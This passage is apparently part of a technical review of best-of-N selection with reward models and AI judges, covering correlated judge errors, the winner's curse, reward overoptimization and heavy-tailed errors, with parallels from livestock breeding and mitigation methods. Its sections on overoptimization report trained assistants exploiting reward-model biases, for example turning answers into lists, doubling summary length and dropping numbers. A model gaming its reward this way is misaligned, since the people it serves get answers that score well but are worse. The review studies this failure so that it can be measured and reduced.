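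The correlation between judges is ambiguous for the same reason. If two equally accurate judges' scores have a correlation of 0.75, each judge could have an accuracy of 0.87 with independent errors, and the mean of their scores would have an accuracy of 0.93. Each could also have an accuracy of 0.71 with an error correlation of 0.5, and the mean would then have an accuracy of 0.76. To tell which is the case, we need either an assumption about the form of the shared error or a measurement from outside the panel.

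Breeders get their outside measurement from relatives. Repeated records on the same animals show how much of the variation is permanent, but not whether genes or lasting environment caused it. *Variation and covariation in strongyle infection in East African shorthorn zebu calves* separates these two causes by also measuring how similar related calves are.

Disagreement between scores can still help identify ambiguous prompts or badly calibrated scores. But Gleave and Irving found in 2022, as Afrin and Shihab recount, that choosing new training examples by how much reward models disagreed did no better than choosing them at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' actual errors.

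### How far search can exploit the error

Best-of-N looks for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the judges overrate it. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overrating of the chosen answer. Let z be the error of the combined score, centred on zero for each prompt, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. This means that the average of exp(λz) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. For K answers and any positive λ,

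**average of max z ≤ (1/λ) log(average of exp(λ max z)) ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2**

The first step holds because the logarithm is concave. The second holds because the exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of all K exponentials. Choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

**expected overrating ≤ √(2v log K)**

The earlier bound on how far the chosen answer falls short of the best one is twice as large, because the judges may both overrate the chosen answer and underrate the best one. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt affects neither the choice nor the shortfall.

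With v = 1 and 16 answers, the bound is 2.35. The largest of 16 independent normal errors averages 1.77, and the chosen answer's error averages 1.25 if merit is also normal with variance 1. Afrin and Shihab note that as K grows, their bound becomes exact for the largest error, but not necessarily for the error of the chosen answer.

Shared errors limit how much adding judges lowers the bound. With 16 answers and nine judges, each with an error variance of 1, the bound falls to 0.78 if the judges' errors are independent but only to 1.61 if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. At that correlation, it would still be 1.49 with unlimited judges. Raising the number of answers to 256 doubles log K, which brings the bound for the nine judges with correlated errors back up to 2.28, almost the bound for a single judge with 16 answers.

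These bounds also hold for a generator that uses earlier scores to adjust each new answer, but only if the errors keep the same average and tails given everything it has already tried. The generator breaks that condition if it finds a weakness in the judges and returns to it.

In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with a single judge, the panel reduced the overrating of the answer chosen from 32 by 33 percent for one generator and 46 percent for another. The chosen answer's shortfall from the best available answer fell by only 10 and 16 percent. They measured merit with another reward model, so the estimate of 1.5 is too low if that model's errors are independent of the panel's, and may be too high if the errors are shared.

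### Reward models with a common origin

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) varied what its reward models had in common. It started with five language models at each of three sizes, each pretrained from scratch with a different random seed and so on a different sample of the text. Fine-tuning each one five times on the same preference data gave 25 reward models per size for each task. On data similar to the training data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate.

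Reward models' scores diverged when the models were used for selection. In a summarisation task, each of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries. When other models with the same pretraining scored the picks, the improvement was about 89 percent of what the selecting model had measured, compared with about 76 percent for models with a different pretraining. The gap suggests that reward models with the same pretraining share errors. Even 76 percent may be too high, because all the models learned from the same preference data.

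Averaging reward models improved selection more when the models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model compared the selected summaries with summaries produced without selection. It scored the selected summary higher 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3 percent with an average of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 percent with an average of five from different pretraining runs.

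Some errors survived even when the reward models came from different pretrainings. When the experiments used these models to train an assistant, about half of its answers became lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and a model trained for factual consistency left out numbers. The individual reward models mostly gave higher scores to the same changes, so their average did too. A separate language model not trained on the preference data detected more of this decline in quality than the larger reward model trained on that data.

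*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result theoretically. As an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the best model according to the ensemble's average reward. If the reward models' individual errors average to zero, that model is also the best by true merit. If the reward models share a bias, the trained model instead approaches the best model for the biased reward.

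Disagreement between reward models may be least informative for answers unlike anything in their training data, because the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore penalise unusual answers directly. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is unusual. In tests of choosing among 512 answers to school mathematics problems, adding this penalty to the reward raised the share of correct choices from 71.5 to 81.1 percent.

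### Models from different companies

Judges from different companies may still share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on a 71-model public leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

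On the first leaderboard, being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, but accuracy mattered more. In the regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, since strong models that agree on an answer marked wrong are sometimes right. But the pattern held across companies and architectures, so a developer who picks the best model from each company may still get closely correlated errors.

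Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number of independent votes directly. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. Across 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were therefore worth 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five of them, and a larger panel of this kind could reach at most about 2.6.

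The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas the expected rate with independent errors is about 0.02 percent. Unanimous votes were still more reliable than split votes, which were wrong 37 percent of the time.

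Using judges from different families lowered the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 between families. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Most of these results concern errors across different questions, whereas best-of-N depends on errors among answers to the same prompt. Kohli's test on RewardBench comes closer because its judges choose between two answers to one prompt. The nine judges were worth 1.99 votes. Their majority was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best judge, but a developer needs labelled answers to identify that judge.

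Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from such a panel. This is strictly true only if all judges have the same error variance and all pairs have the same correlation, in which case equal weights are best anyway. In the main test, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so unequal weights could in principle do better. But they are hard to estimate, and the weights Kohli fitted to the correlations helped on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset.

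### Where independent errors come from

A new judge is most likely to make different mistakes if it was trained on different data or works in a different way. *Helping or Herding?* supports choosing judges with different pretraining over refits of the same pretrained model, and its outside evaluator illustrates the value of different preference data. Coming from a different company is weaker evidence that a judge will make different mistakes, because companies may train on much the same text and preferences.

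Executable checks differ more fundamentally, because confident comments and tidy formatting don't affect whether a program passes a test. A test can miss a bug in a case it doesn't cover, but there is little reason for that mistake to coincide with errors caused by a reward model's stylistic bias.

Human labels are also more independent than the models', at least on Kohli's tasks. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. But the right answer on those tasks was the majority view of human annotators, so the comparison cannot detect mistakes that most people make. If people and reward models both prefer confident writing, for example, adding human ratings may not correct that error.

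Adding one score with independent errors can help more than adding many with correlated errors. Suppose a developer has nine equally accurate judges with an error correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding a tenth judge of the same kind raises this effective number by only 0.03. Adding one with the same accuracy but independent errors raises it by 1.0 if the new judge gets 31 percent of the total weight. In a plain mean of all ten, the new judge gets 10 percent, and the effective number rises only to 2.6.

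## What does strong selection do to tails and unmeasured qualities?

The harder a developer selects, the more errors inflate the scores of the chosen answers. This can have three consequences: the winner's score overstates its merit, qualities that nobody scored get worse, and true merit falls or stops rising. The winner's score overstates its merit even when selection works as intended, but true merit cannot fall under the normal-distribution model behind the gain formula.

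### The winner's score overstates its merit

Suppose a score is the sum of merit and an independent error, both normal with variance 1. The best of 16 answers then scores on average 1.77 × √2, or 2.50, above the mean. Merit accounts for 1.25 of that lead and error for the other 1.25. In general,

**winner's average error = selection intensity × error variance / standard deviation of the score**

With an accuracy of 0.5, the error variance is three times the variance of merit. The winner leads by 3.53, of which 2.65 is error. The winner is still the best choice available, but a developer who reports its score as its quality exaggerates the gain fourfold. Multiplying the lead by the squared accuracy corrects the estimate if the normal model holds.

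*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same result from the breeder's equation for systems that propose changes to themselves and adopt the one that scores highest. The overstatement grows when most proposals are harmful and the system adopts only those that appear to help. Suppose a change lowers performance by one point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The change appears to help 16 percent of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53 points, so the measured gain averages about half a point.

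A judge can also overrate answers before any selection. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the right answers to competition mathematics problems. For single answers, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 14 percentage points under strict instructions and 29 points under lenient ones. The squared-accuracy correction doesn't remove this bias because it applies only to the winner's lead over the average.

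The usual remedy is to evaluate the winner with a score that was not used to choose it. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows how to do this when a judge has already graded every answer several times. With three grades per answer, the developer picks a winner on the first two and records its third grade, repeats this with each of the other grades held out, and averages the three recorded grades. If the grades are independent, this average is an unbiased estimate of the grade that a winner chosen on two grades would receive on average.

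Shah and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the grades, no unbiased estimate exists if the developer uses every available grade to choose an answer. But one fresh grade for the winner is enough to provide one. With 16 answers and three grades each, this takes 49 judge calls instead of 48.

The unbiased holdout estimate varies more than the biased estimate, which reports the higher average. For two equally good answers with ten grades each and an error variance of 1 per grade, Shah and Li's formula gives the holdout estimate a mean squared error of 0.17. The biased estimate has an error of 0.10, so it is better for a single prompt. When the estimates are averaged over 100 such prompts, the random errors largely cancel but the bias remains, and the mean squared error is about 0.002 for the holdout estimate and 0.033 for the biased one.

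A fresh grade from the same judge also repeats any error the judge makes every time. If half of the error variance persists from call to call, and the choice was based on the average of two grades, a third grade retains two thirds of the overstatement. Averaging more grades before choosing raises that fraction. The holdout method therefore estimates the judge's average grade, and the developer still needs a judge with independent errors to estimate merit.

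Repeating the whole search and checking that the results agree does not help either. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) considers 2,981 independent estimates of a quantity whose true value is 0, each with a standard error of 0.1. The largest estimate averages 0.354, with a standard deviation of only 0.033 between repetitions. The overstated result varies a third as much as an estimate chosen in advance, although two repetitions almost never select the same candidate.

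### Qualities that nobody scored

Selection also changes every quality correlated with the score, whether or not anyone measures it. Breeders call this a correlated response:

**change in an unscored quality = selection intensity × its correlation with the score × its standard deviation**

If an unscored quality has a correlation of −0.3 with the score, best-of-16 lowers that quality by 0.53 standard deviations and best-of-1,000 by 0.97. The correlation can arise because better answers really are worse in that quality, or because of the score's error. For example, a reward model that overrates confident answers selects for overconfidence even if confidence is unrelated to merit.

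In the linear model, selecting less hard doesn't reduce the loss of the unscored quality per unit of merit gained. If the score has an accuracy of 0.5, each standard deviation of merit gained lowers the unscored quality by 0.6 standard deviations at every N. So at any N, selection is beneficial overall if a standard deviation of the unscored quality is worth less than 1.67 times a standard deviation of merit, and harmful if it is worth more.

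The choice of N matters more when answers must meet a minimum on the unscored quality. Suppose answers more than two standard deviations below average on that quality are unacceptable. These make up 2.3 percent of all answers, about 6 percent of best-of-16 winners and about 14 percent of best-of-1,000 winners.

Livestock breeding provides the longest record of such effects. The growth rate of chickens rose almost fivefold in less than half a century, and the annual milk yield of dairy cows has risen by about 140 kg a year since the 1970s. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998) concluded in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* that animals from highly productive populations appear to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. They suggested that when selection directs more of an animal's finite resources to production,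 fewer are left for other demands, such as coping with stress.

Later evidence mostly agrees. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, blame past breeding goals that focused on growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare. Poor fertility, lameness and udder infections now lead farmers to cull animals early. According to *Research in Reproduction*, about 60 percent of pregnancy attempts in dairy cattle fail, and selecting pigs for larger litters has produced more sick and undersized piglets.

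Such figures mix the effect of selection with the effects of changes in feeding and housing over the same decades. Comparisons between selected lines are better evidence. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* describes a meta-analysis in which selecting poultry for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function. It also reports that chickens from a fast-growing line were more susceptible to Marek's disease, a viral infection, than chickens from a slower-growing line.

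Not every side effect is harmful, and breeders can't always predict the direction. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites hens with high feed efficiency that were less aggressive and hens selected for egg production that were more aggressive. Pigs selected for lean growth became more fearful, and the muscle changes that sped up their growth also spoiled some of the meat.

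A side effect may also stay hidden until conditions change. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield on the welfare of dairy cows* explains that better feeding can support both milk production and health until resources run short again. A correlation measured on well-fed animals may therefore understate how much selection harms health when resources are scarce.

Breeders responded by scoring traits they had ignored. According to Groen Kennisnet, selection in dairy cattle shifted towards health and reproduction around 2000, when falling fertility had become apparent. *Research in Reproduction* nevertheless found little improvement in fertility over the decade before its publication.

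A developer can look for side effects much sooner by comparing winners with randomly chosen answers to similar prompts. About 56 answers of each kind give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 0.53 standard deviations. This comparison works only for qualities that someone thinks to check, and correcting one known side effect may leave others in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. In those methods, correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

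### What a fall in merit implies

The gain formula implies that merit keeps rising with N as long as accuracy is positive. A more general formula shows what has to happen for merit to fall. Let Q(u) be the average merit of answers at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) is the merit of answers that score higher than 99 percent of the others. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the identity

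**expected merit of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1**

The factor N u^(N−1) is the density of the highest of N random quantiles. At N = 64, that highest quantile has a 50% chance of being above roughly the 99th percentile. Adding one answer to N changes expected merit by ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u). Here u^N is the probability that the first N answers all lie below quantile u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one lies above it. Both factors are positive, so an extra answer can lower expected merit only if Q falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues also prove that the best-of-N curve never has more turning points than Q.

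A fall therefore means that, somewhere in the range, higher-scoring answers are worse. Accuracy may not reveal this because it is an average over all candidates. Cochran warned that the gain from intense selection depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, where breeders have the fewest observations. Finney warned that the formula that assumes normality also tends to overestimate the gain from further selection once earlier rounds have skewed the distribution.

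### Measured curves

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for true merit, and used its preferences to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with the smaller models and measured the result with the large one. For best-of-N, the gain in merit followed

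**R = d(α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N**

The quantity d² is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of all answers. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400 and is still about 1.16 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000.

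Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues noted that independent normal errors can't explain the falling curves, so either the errors had another distribution or the relation between score and merit changed under selection.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the law. They prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which the merits of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ:

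**gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))**

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used for training, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Selecting harder raises the limit only until K reaches the logarithmic term. Beyond that, the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for merit, and three smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and found the N with the highest average merit. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak merit, log M explained 99.0 percent, and √M explained 80.3 percent. The first two results are too close to tell apart, but the tests with the larger reward models favoured √(log M).

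Under that law, adding data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. The theory also limits how high merit peaks, but explaining why merit then falls requires looking at the errors.

### When a very high score stops being good news

Suppose 30 percent of answers are right and have a merit of 1, while wrong answers have a merit of 0. An answer that scores 10 has an error of 9 if it is right and 10 if it is wrong. The probability that it is right depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

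With normal errors, an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, so the answer is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, however large the error already is. With Student's t errors, whose tails fall only as a power of the error's size, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally common, so the score is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

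| Score | Chance of being right, normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 57% |
| 5 | 97% | 54% | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 54% | 39% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 54% | 33% |

Gui and colleagues distinguish three cases when errors are independent of merit. As N grows, the selected answer's merit keeps rising towards its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the average of all answers with heavy-tailed errors.

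Normal errors can also cause a fall if they are larger for bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right answers whose scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers with a lower mean μ₀ and a larger standard deviation σ₀. The best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above their mean. Setting the best right answer equal to the best wrong one gives the approximate turning point:

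**n\* = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²))**

If right answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, the turning point is at an N of about 7 when the standard deviation of wrong answers is 1.5, about 260 when it is 1.3, and beyond any practical N when it is 1.1. The formula gives only the order of magnitude of the best N, but it shows that a small difference in spread moves the turning point a lot.

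Such falls are more common with some tasks and reward models than with others. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. One reward model did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others made results worse from the first extra answer, and one of these, with 340 billion parameters, lost 7.6 points.

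Yu and colleagues, who developed the penalty for unusual answers described earlier, also found declines outside programming. With one older reward model, the share of right choices on school mathematics fell from a peak of 79.3 percent to 71.5 percent at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. Gui and colleagues tested other reward models on mathematics, with up to 256 answers, and found no reliable decline when the reward model received its normal input. The two results are compatible, because selecting from 512 answers reaches further into the tail and the reward models differ.

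### Heavy-tailed errors in theory

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study scores that are the sum of merit and an independent error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than merit's, the average merit of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average of all answers as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and merit has no upper limit, average merit rises without limit.

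When a sum of heavy-tailed variables is large, it is usually because one term is extreme. If the error has the heavier tail, that term is nearly always the error, and the answer's merit is only ordinary.

Their main concern is training with a penalty on KL divergence, which developers use to keep a model close to its starting point. With heavy-tailed scores, this penalty can fail completely. A model that gives an answer scoring 1,000 once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 1. One that gives an answer scoring a million once in a million answers raises it by the same amount while changing its behaviour even less. So for any average score, some model can reach it with almost no divergence and no gain in merit.

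Best-of-N can't exploit rare answers as easily as penalised training can, because it has to draw them first. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the average reward under best-of-N grows at most as a power of log N for a class of tails that includes some heavier than exponential, but not power laws such as Student's t. Best-of-N therefore avoids the severe failure found in penalised training. But a bound on the score doesn't ensure that merit rises with the score, and the threshold result of Kwa and colleagues still applies.

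Kwa and colleagues also checked real reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 language-model answers were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for high-scoring strings, but using the best string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, with a large increase in divergence. They took this as evidence of light tails.

Later work makes that evidence less reassuring. *Tail Competition* finds reversals with purely normal scores, so the absence of heavy tails doesn't rule them out. Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the highest scores alone to predict where limiting N would help, and did no better than chance. Predictions based on the merit of top-scoring answers were nearly perfect, and those based on ordinary ranking accuracy, which is easier to measure, were almost as good.

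### One wild score among three

The winner's score is inflated however the scores are combined, but with a more accurate index, error makes up a smaller share of the winner's lead. In staged selection, every score that helped choose the winner is inflated, including the last. No procedure protects a quality that none of its scores reflects. For example, requiring a minimum correctness score does not protect an unscored quality that is unrelated to correctness.

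The procedures differ most when one score occasionally contains a huge error. Suppose merit has a variance of 1, and three reward models measure it with independent normal errors of variance 1. In addition, each model has a 1 percent chance of wildly overrating any given answer. The size of this extra error varies so much that, whenever any answer has one, the largest decides which answer has the highest mean. The gains in merit are then approximately as follows:

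| N | Mean, without wild errors | Mean, with wild errors | Lowest score, with wild errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| 64 | 2.03 | 0.29 | 1.93 |

With 16 answers and three models, there are 48 chances of a wild error, and 38 percent of prompts have at least one. With 64 answers, 85 percent do. The gain from selecting on the mean score therefore peaks at N of about 10 and then declines. Selecting on the lowest score, which works like independent culling, is unaffected by a wild error unless all three models make one about the same answer. When there are no wild errors, this method loses 6 percent of the gain at N = 16.

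If the models share the wild errors, so that all three overrate the same 1 percent of answers, selecting on the lowest score offers no protection. At N = 16, selecting on the mean gains 1.30 and selecting on the lowest score gains 1.23. At N = 64, these gains fall to about 1.07 and 1.02.

Ranking by the lowest score helps because it ignores the outlier. Ranking by the median of the three scores also does this, and gains about as much at N = 16. By Cochran's theorem, any rule that ignores the outlier is preferable to the plain mean here, because the mean overstates the expected merit of an answer with one score far above the other two.

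### Selecting less hard

A developer who distrusts the highest scores can draw fewer answers. Under the normal model this always reduces the expected gain, but only moderately, because selection intensity grows slowly with the number of answers, N. Reducing N from 64 to 16 loses about a quarter of the gain.

Gui and colleagues used labelled answers to set the limit on N. They used half of the prompts to check whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average and to choose the limit, then tested it on the other half. In the six combinations with bad tails, the share of right choices rose by 9.2 percentage points compared with N = 32. The average gain across all 65 combinations was only 0.9 points, because most had no problem to fix.

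Another, softer option is exponential tilting, in which the developer picks an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score). A smaller β means weaker selection. Aouad and colleagues found that peak merit under tilting followed the same law as under best-of-N. But tilting by raw scores offers little protection against an outlier. With β = 1, if one answer scores 10 points higher than 15 others that are tied, the developer will still pick it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

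Softening by rank limits how much influence one score can have. If the developer picks at random from the top four of 16 answers, one with a wild score is chosen only a quarter of the time. But in the example with three reward models, this rule gains about 0.95 at N = 16, practically the same as always taking the highest mean, because it does better on prompts with a wild error and worse on those without one. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, softening by rank did about as well as limiting N, with a gain of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations.

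Pessimistic scoring, such as Yu and colleagues' penalty for unusual answers, lowers only the scores that seem unreliable. In their tests, the percentages of right choices at the best N and at N = 512 were:

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
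| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the fall on every task, although Yu and colleagues trained it only on school mathematics. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was evidently a poor guide for those two tasks, so replacing it would help a developer more than tuning the penalty.

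A penalty for unusual answers can also rule out an unusually good one. Yu and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original. They argue that it penalises all unusual answers equally, including those the reward model has scored correctly.

Whichever method developers use, they need labels from the part of the score distribution that selection reaches. A random sample of 100 labelled answers contains on average one from the top percentile, the source of half the winners at N = 64. Labelling the highest-scoring answers to each prompt is far more informative, but the test still covers N only up to the number of answers drawn per prompt. Gui and colleagues prove that a curve still rising at the largest N tested may turn down beyond it, because a defect in the top thousandth of scores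 has almost no effect until N approaches 1,000.
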